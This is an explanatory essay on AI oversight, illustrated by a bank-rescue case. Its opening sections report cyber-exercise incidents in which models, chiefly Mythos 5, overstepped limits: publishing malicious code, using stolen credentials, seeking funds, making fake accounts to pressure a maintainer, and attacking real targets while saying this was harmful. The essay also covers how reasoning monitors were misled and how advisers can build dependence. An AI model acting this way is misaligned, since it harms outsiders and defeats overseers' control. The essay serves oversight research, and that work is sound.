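The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It also looked for money to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an account. This is a small, real example of an agent seeking resources because they would help with its task, but it is far from a bid for control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal anything.

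The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real. It may have stopped by luck, because it mostly carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

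The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They had run one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

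Both organisations ran these tests with cyber safeguards turned off, and the exercises included instructions to hack, which a finance ministry would not give. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its own testing before release.

### What the model said and what it did

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was a simulation. By September, it had written that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

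UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a direct test of this, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In one test, they let Mythos 5 continue the task while another program faked the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. In a separate test, they asked it outright about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

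After about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 added facts, it went on attacking in every run that the researchers observed. When they then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also wrote more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, so its restraint is hard to interpret.

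These results support the warning that the ministry would learn little about an agent by asking it questions. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence for the same reason. It shows only that a model can recognise a monstrous plan described to it, and Mythos 5 could do that too. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the training data that would settle this. They also caution that their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises.

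An agent's record of good behaviour can also mislead. In a second experiment, the same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in 32%, while none of the others exceeded 8%. (GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its figure may not reflect what it would do if it believed they were real.) When models held back, some reasoned mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while Mythos 5 reasoned mainly that it was impractical. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell these reasons apart, but restraint based on impracticality may end as soon as the agent has better access or more ability.

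The gap between answers and actions could also be useful, because a copy of the model that isn't trying to finish the task may judge an action better than the copy carrying it out. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The judging copy probably shouldn't read the working copy's reasoning, though. Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the target was simulated.

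### Approving each action

One middle course is to let the agent do the work but make it ask a person before each step. In principle, this restores the human step that is lost when the system carries out the plan itself. Programmers have worked this way with coding agents, so there is some evidence on how well it works. Nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which was using it to justify replacing human approval with an automated check.

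Claude Code users accepted 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. A high rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless, but many users had also stopped reading requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically.

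A controlled experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them they were being evaluated, but not on what. It then replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

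The testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that weren't theirs, and officials guarding a nation's deposits would presumably be more careful. But the officials would also face far more requests. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 approvals would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten officials, and each would pass the fiftieth request within half an hour. If they caught errors at the testers' overall rate, they would stop one or two of the agent's ten serious errors a day. At the testers' rate for long sessions, they would stop one every two days.

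An earlier version of the automated check let through 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour inside the company. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems, and a bank rescue would surely count as high-stakes.

People seem to review plans better than single actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it put to them but only 3% of requests for single actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The ministry could similarly have officials debate the rescue plan, approve the irreversible steps one by one, and leave the rest to the agent and an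 automated check.

This would focus people's attention where they seem to use it best, but somebody must still decide what each approval covers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. An official who approves "renegotiate with the bondholders" has not said whether the agent may threaten to let the bank fail, and the agent may reach that point overnight, when the official is unavailable.

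## How an adviser gains power over the people it advises

If the ministry doesn't want an agent acting overnight, it can choose the second version of the bank case, in which the system only proposes plans. The usual argument for the safety of this version is that nobody has to take advice, so an official who dislikes a rescue plan can ignore it.

An official can ignore any single plan an advisory system proposes, but it is less clear that an official who has followed its plans every week for three years can still do so. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that the freedom to ignore advice applies to a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a whole relationship. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows every turn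 and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

### How reliance grows

Earlier writers on oracles suspected that a persuasive oracle acts on the world through its readers. Oberman models this mathematically using **reliance**, written ε (epsilon), which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the system's advice. In each round, the system sends a message, and the person follows its recommendation with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The system is an oracle that nobody heeds when ε = 0 and an agent acting through a human when ε = 1.

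Reliance changes from one round to the next:

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here ε′ is reliance in the next round, and δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, as it might if officials resumed their own analysis. η (eta) measures how strongly the system's latest message builds dependence. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or very engaging one. The factor 1 − ε is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly the higher it already is. If η were 0.1 in every round and δ were 0.05, reliance would climb from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.185, and eventually level off at two thirds.

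Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure for themselves if the system sent the worst possible messages. As ε rises, this guarantee falls or stays the same, provided the system can recommend anything the person might have done alone, which is realistic for a system that writes free text.

The guarantee can fall even if the system is benevolent. Suppose the system always recommends what the officials would have chosen without it, so they lose nothing by following it. If ε is 0.8 and the recommendations later turn bad, the officials will act on their own judgement only one time in five. In that case they have given the system both trust and real authority, even though it has no access to any account.

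### When it pays to build dependence

A system can behave this way without having power as a goal. In Oberman's model, its reward in each round is the user's approval, which has two parts. The first is the approval the message earns by its content. The second is a bonus, αε, which arises because a user who already defers to the system second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher. α (alpha) sets the size of the bonus.

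The most helpful answer scores highest for its content. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it scores lower by an amount c. For example, the ministry's system might give a good estimate of the bank's losses but leave out the method officials would need to redo the estimate themselves. The officials would be slightly less satisfied with that answer but more likely to consult the system again.

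Whether this benefits the system depends on how much it values later approval. Approval one round from now counts γ (gamma) times as much as approval now, where γ is the discount factor. A patient system has a γ close to 1.

Suppose the officials don't rely on the system yet. One dependence-building message costs c straight away and raises reliance by η in the next round, which adds αη to approval. By the round after that, a share δ of the extra reliance has faded, leaving αη(1 − δ), and so on. With discounting, the later gains add up to

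αηγ + αηγ²(1 − δ) + αηγ³(1 − δ)² + … = αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The message pays if this sum is larger than c. Multiplying out gives αηγ > c − cγ(1 − δ), and collecting the terms in γ gives the patience threshold:

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

A system below this threshold does best by always giving its most helpful answer. If reliance doesn't fade (δ = 0), a system above the threshold does best by building dependence early and then stopping, because each further message makes less of the remaining independent behaviour dependent.

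In Oberman's worked example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. A system with a γ of 0.95 is above it. In a relationship with no end date, that system would send 64 dependence-building messages in a row, stop when reliance reached about 0.47, and give its best answers from then on. With a γ of 0.99, it would stop when reliance reached about 0.90.

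Now suppose the system gives advice in short sessions, and reliance returns to zero after each one. In a session of 15 rounds, a dependence-building message in the first round can raise approval in the next 14. After discounting, those gains total 0.0973, which is less than the 0.1 the system loses by sending the message, so it never sends one. With a sixteenth round, the gains rise to 0.1020, and the system gains more than it loses by sending the message in the first round.

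Actual influence rises much less than the incentive does. In a 16-round session, only one such message is worth sending, and it raises reliance to 0.01. By the same arithmetic, 12 are worth sending in a 30-round session, and they raise reliance to about 0.11. Still, a ministry that tested the system for an afternoon could miss the behaviour entirely, because the same system with the same reward gives honest best answers in short sessions and slightly worse ones in long relationships.

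### Safeguards inside the model

Oberman compares three safeguards. The first is a check at launch, in which testers confirm that reliance starts low and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes the second test, because ε is defined as the most that any message can shift behaviour. The test of starting reliance is informative, but only about the first day. Oberman proves that no limit calculated from starting reliance alone, without regard to how long the relationship will last, can rule out an almost total loss of the person's guarantee.

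A cap holds ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. The ministry might require officials to settle 19 out of 20 cases without consulting the system, which would cap reliance at about 0.05. A cap limits how much of the guarantee the officials can lose, but the general bound is loose. The loss is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², while the total at stake is 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.95, a cap of 0.05 gives a maximum loss of 20, which equals the total at stake. That is the worst case across all possible situations. In Oberman's simple example, the share lost is only ε.

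A cap also can't undo decisions the system has already steered people into. Suppose that in every round a capped adviser has a 1% chance of talking the ministry into an irreversible step, such as selling the deposit insurer. After 300 rounds, the chance that the ministry has avoided that step is about 5%.

The third safeguard is the memory reset, which the 2012 oracle papers recommended for a different reason. In Oberman's model, a short enough session removes the system's incentive to build dependence. But the proof assumes that reliance returns to zero with each reset. Wiping the system's memory doesn't change the officials' habits, so the ministry might have to rotate the officials as well. The incentive also remains if the system's rewards continue across sessions. Like the cap, a reset cannot reverse earlier steering. It also makes the system a worse adviser, because the system forgets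 every previous conversation.

### People who think about the advice

Oberman's model assumes that people either follow advice or do what they would have done anyway. Its largest omission is people who draw their own conclusions from the advice. In the driving example, somebody told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. An official might learn from a rescue plan that one pension fund holds most of the bank's bonds, and draft a different plan. Oberman shows that people who can use the information in the messages always have at least as strong a guarantee as the people in the model, so the model overstates their loss.

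This is important because people seek advice mainly to learn something. The model fits an official who signs whatever the adviser sends much better than one who argues with it.

Reliance in the model also depends only on how strongly messages build dependence, not on whether the advice turns out to be right. Oberman chose this to get a guarantee that holds however good or bad the advice is, but a real ministry would presumably trust its system less after a failed rescue. The model has only one adviser, uses a single number for reliance on every subject, and leaves out changes in what people want. The values of α, c and η are illustrative, so the difference between 15 and 16 rounds is not an estimate for any real assistant.

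How much people defer, and whether they defer more over time, are questions for experiments and records of use.

### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary use. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, and for ones in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Each kind occurred in severe form in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and the most common was the potential for false beliefs, at 0.076%.

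Milder cases are more common, and their frequency varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle reached at least a moderate level, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. In the clearest cases of deference, people asked what to say to a partner, apparently sent the reply word for word, and came back for the next one. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

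These rates are low, and most of them measure potential. The classifiers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and a person who regrets a message may never tell the system. Seeing conversations in isolation also meant the researchers couldn't tell whether any one person's reliance grew. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but a change in the kind of user who leaves ratings may be part of the explanation.

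The ratings bear on Oberman's assumption that building dependence lowers approval at first. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They rated conversations below average only when there were signs, often including regret, of an action or value judgement that wasn't really theirs. If dependence-building replies please people immediately, c is zero or negative, and the patience threshold disappears. Even a system that optimised only for the next rating would then send such replies, and short sessions would not prevent it.

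That would be a worse situation than the one Oberman describes, though the evidence for it is indirect. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting replies by its scores did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

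*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal topics said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. When the system had personal details about the participant, the share who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% followed even the advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes.

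People reported their own behaviour. Following the advice was mostly reasonable, since only 0.09% of the system's messages were potentially harmful, but the advice produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

People are warier of letting a system act for them than of consulting it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 participants a choice of three AI advisers for various everyday tasks. Participants refused all three 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a system may meet less resistance as an adviser than as an agent, even if people then do whatever it recommends.

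### How far conversation changes minds

An adviser with its own aims would have to persuade people who had other plans. Several large experiments have measured how well current models can do this.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, and models told to rely on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points. A conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people about 40% more than a 200-word written message, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

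In these experiments, using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Developers' choices in later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The gradual gain from size among these 2025 models is a weak guide to how persuasive a system far beyond any human would be. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, in one case more than 25 per conversation, which is more than most listeners will check.

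Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 14,779 people, in which models asked participants to sign real petitions under their own names. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach worked worst of the eight compared. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. Signing a petition takes little effort, but an official who already leans towards a rescue and only needs a push to sign is in a similar position to those people.

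All these participants were paid to have a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

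The eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But even among people who did hear the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

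This is the best evidence against the idea that an assistant can quietly take over its users' opinions. If reliance were building up, the effect might have grown over time, but the weekly surveys showed no clear growth. People also noticed the influence, rating the covert version as more biased, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In Oberman's terms, a clumsy attempt at influence may lower reliance instead of raising it.

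Unlike these users, the ministry's officials ask the system about the bank every day, so the subject always comes up, and the system can reply at any length. Their situation is much closer to the open conversation. The officials also expect a recommendation, so a system that argues for one won't look suspicious. Velez and colleagues found that average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before anyone received covert arguments. That is a small rise among people with a financial incentive to use the chatbot, but a superintelligent system that kept solving the ministry's problems could earn trust much faster.

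### Following advice that is wrong

High reliance on advice would matter less if people reliably rejected bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do this by choosing questions that an AI model got wrong almost every time. In five experiments, they asked a total of 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer.

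In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Without the AI, people were right 28% of the time and their average confidence was about 30. With it, they were right 10% of the time and their average confidence was about 76. The AI reduced declining just as much when its advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

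Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. When they gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and accuracy with the AI rose from 10% to 17%. People with the same stakes but no AI were right 33% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave, who call this pattern "cognitive surrender". In those experiments too, people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

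Film trivia is an extreme case, since most people have no other way to find the answer and little reason to care. But even expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experienced tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% for online crowd workers. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

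Other studies found much more independence. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation and then chose again. For each extra unit of distance between a person's first choice and the recommendation, their final choice was about 0.93 units further from it, so people seem to have largely kept their own plans. Adding a written rationale made no detectable difference. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with bad justifications.

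The results may differ because the pension savers had already made a choice when the advice arrived, while most of the film participants had no answer of their own. This is only a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways, but it suggests that the ministry should have officials write down their own forecast before they see the system's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports a similar approach, finding that collecting human and AI judgements independently and then combining them is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

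However, people can lose accuracy by overriding an adviser. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI. Richer displays of the AI's advice made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. People overrode 44% of the wrong advice with the plainest display and 35% with the richest, but their overall accuracy was higher with the richest display because most of the advice was good.

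Advice can also correct people's mistakes. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than open conversation had in their own study. So the power to change minds can leave people better or worse informed, depending on what the system uses it for.

### Losing the skill to disagree

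Officials can write down their own forecast only if they still know how to make one. Oberman's model treats what a person would do alone as fixed, but people who stop practising a skill usually get worse at it. Oberman acknowledges this and notes that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent it. A reset might return reliance to zero but leave the ministry with officials who can't run a rescue on their own.

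Losing a skill can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. A ministry's staff could forget how to format a prospectus without losing anything important, but if they forgot how to tell a solvent bank from an insolvent one, they could not tell whether a forecast was wrong.

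In Aghion and Tirole's model, the value of the right to overrule is proportional to the chance that the boss understands the options. If lack of practice cut that chance from 5% to 1%, the right would be worth a fifth as much, even if the rules about who signs stayed the same.

There is much less direct evidence of lost skill than of persuasion. A 20-minute conversation or a set of six film questions is too short to reveal it, and Sharma and colleagues measured what happened to users in a conversation but not what they could still do without the system. Marcoccia and colleagues cite brain measurements suggesting that help from a language model changes people's mental activity during a task. That makes some loss of skill more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone became worse at working alone.

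An adviser can be designed to keep people in practice. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) point out that a calculator does arithmetic for people without making them better at it. They contrast proposed moral advisers that would suggest the best course of action with a proposed "Socratic" adviser that would ask questions to make the user think more carefully. The ministry's system could likewise ask officials what they think would happen to small firms if the bank closed, and comment on their answer before giving its own.

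Rejecting a system's advice does more harm as the system improves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. If they treated a system that was right 99% of the time the same way, they would be right only about 72% of the time. Officials who noticed this would sensibly start to overrule the system less, and a minister who had to explain a failed rescue would find it hard to defend having overruled it. Officials would come to accept nearly all of the system's advice because it was good, even if the system never flattered them. If the system later turned out to be misaligned, they would be just as exposed as if it had set out to make them dependent.

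## Predictions that change what they predict

An adviser gains influence as people come to rely on its plans. An oracle that offers no plans can also influence events, because people act on forecasts too. In the first version of the bank case, the officials ask only how likely the bank is to fail. Suppose they publish the probability. If it is low, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the bank very probably survives. If it is high, they rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Either forecast can be accurate, even though the bank and its loans are the same in both cases.

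A **self-fulfilling prediction** comes true because somebody announced it. Predictions can also defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the subject, mentions traffic forecasts, since drivers who hear about a jam may take another road. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects make accurate economic forecasting generally impossible.

Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him in 1954. Their argument can be shown on a graph with the announced chance of failure along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. If the resulting chance changes without jumps as the announced chance changes, the curve must cross the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is still right after everyone has read it. The curve can cross more than once, so several different forecasts may be accurate.

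### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

Suppose an oracle forecasts the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 2%. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. The oracle's forecast will depend on how its developers score its answers.

A standard method is the logarithmic scoring rule. The forecaster's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong costs a great deal. If the true chance of failure is q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is

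−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

For a fixed q, this is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call such a rule "proper" because a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting honestly. Developers use the same rule to train language models to predict text. But if the forecast affects the outcome, q depends on p.

| Forecast | Chance of failure that follows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
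| 2% | 2% | 0.098 |
| 30% | 2% | 0.374 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.515 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

The forecasts of 2% and 99% are both accurate, but a system that minimises its expected loss will announce 99%, and the bank will almost certainly fail. The system would do this even without any aim of harming the bank, because a 99% chance of failure leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than a 2% chance. If the bank failed only 0.5% of the time when depositors were calm, the expected loss from the calm forecast would be 0.031, and the system would announce 0.5% instead.

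The oracle's record would not reveal the problem. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an algorithm that can randomise can always efficiently find forecasts that are right on average, even when people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. But such forecasts can be worthless. Suppose the ministry rescues every bank whose forecast chance of failure is 50% or more, which cuts its actual chance to 2%, and neglects the rest, which then fail 80% of the time. Any single number the oracle announced for a bank would be wrong once the ministry responded. If the oracle instead announced 49.9% for about 62% of banks, chosen at random, and 50.1% for the others, about half of them would fail, much as forecast, but the ministry would have learned nothing about any particular bank. Perdomo points out that someone looking at such a record might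 conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence on the outcomes.

The problem also arises outside finance. If a model predicts that some patients will die and doctors give up on them, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn about this kind of harm in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

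### Selecting an answer and landing on one

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a forecaster could come to exploit its own influence, even though developers don't usually train it to. The forecaster might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep only the best-scoring forecasters, so a ministry that renewed its contract with whichever of five had the best record could end up with the one that made banks most predictable. A forecaster trained only on past events, which its answers couldn't change, might keep pursuing a good score after it learns that its answers can now change events. Or developers might build powerful systems by some method other than gradually adjusting them, as they do today.

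A system that chooses its answers for their score may not be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers react gradually. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if announced. By their formula, however, announcing about 97% gives the smallest logarithmic loss, although the true chance is then about 94%. The exaggeration makes the run more certain, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

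The same thing can happen when only one forecast is accurate. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% plus a fifth of whatever the oracle announces. The only accurate forecast is 12.5%, and its expected squared error is 0.109. Announcing 0% gives a true chance of 10% and an expected squared error of 0.100, so a system scored on squared error would tell depositors that the bank can't fail. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can fix this for yes-or-no questions, but it must penalise some errors exponentially more than others, and it still favours one of the extreme forecasts. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

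Other systems reach a self-fulfilling answer without optimising which one they reach. Suppose developers keep adjusting the forecast towards what happened after the last one. In the newspaper example, a first forecast of 50% would drift down to 10%, and one of 70% would drift up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer, because the final forecast is honest and nothing has optimised the choice between 10% and 90%. For a single bank it may be no better, since an arbitrary starting point decides whether the bank survives. Over thousands of questions the difference is large, because arbitrary starting points should not push events in any one direction, while selection for score pushes them all towards whatever is easiest to predict.

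*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test for selection. Testers tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, ask it about something complicated those people will do later, and check whether it tends to predict simple outcomes. The test is worth trying, but it relies on the model believing the testers.

An oracle may also influence which questions it gets. Suppose its accurate forecasts lead the ministry to close every small, unusual lender. The next year, the oracle will get questions only about large, stable banks, and its average score will rise. Perdomo's result does not cover this, because it assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not which cases come up. Rewarding each answer separately removes the incentive to shape later questions, but the incentive returns if the ministry chooses between oracles based on a whole year's record.

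### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the **counterfactual oracle**, which works as follows:

1. The officials ask for a number that an automatic system can check later.
2. The oracle produces its answer, and a random device decides whether anyone will see it.
3. On rare occasions, perhaps one in a hundred, the device hides the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
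4. On every other occasion the oracle gets no reward and its session ends. Only then do the officials read the answer.

The system is rewarded only when its answer stays hidden, so its best answer is the chance that the bank would fail if nobody read the forecast. It can't increase its reward by forecasting 99% to start a bank run, because depositors can't react to a forecast they never see.

The design removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate people, but its forecasts can still influence them. Suppose depositors are already nervous, and the bank has a 60% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle answers 60%, the officials publish it, depositors run, and the chance rises to 99%. The forecast was wrong, and publishing it caused a run that the oracle had no incentive to cause.

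Armstrong and O'Rorke found the same inaccuracy in a small experiment in which they trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was made public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6, and only a public prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

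The officials also lose some forecasts. When the device hides an answer during a bank run, they must manage without it and can't ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicted that they would ask one, its best answer would describe a world in which they read the second oracle's forecast. A ministry would find this rule hard to follow in a crisis. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the oracle uses to make its forecasts. Officials then see every answer, but each one depends on how well that model represents a world without it. Neither version suits an adviser, because a rescue plan can't be scored unless someone has read it.

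### Answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the **low-bandwidth oracle**, picks its answer from a list that people have checked in advance. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. Like the 2012 limit to yes-or-no replies, a short list leaves little room for persuasion. The reward must cover only one answer at a time, or the oracle could spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking replies. Two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer could also split a harmful message between them, unless somebody can verify the first half before asking for the second.

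Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent a bank run. Suppose the list contains only "fails" and "survives", depositors treat these as forecasts above and below 50%, and the oracle earns a point for being right. If it answers "fails", it will be right 99% of the time, and if it answers "survives", 98%. It therefore answers "fails", and that one word is enough to start the run. Armstrong and O'Rorke accept this, and recommend the design for questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The ministry could safely ask which of five branches has misreported its loans, but not whether the bank will fail, which is the question it cares about most.

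They also suggest having the oracle choose from a list. To find the most promising research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This method requires trying both options, so a ministry couldn't use it to choose between two plans for rescuing the same bank.

### Asking about each possible response

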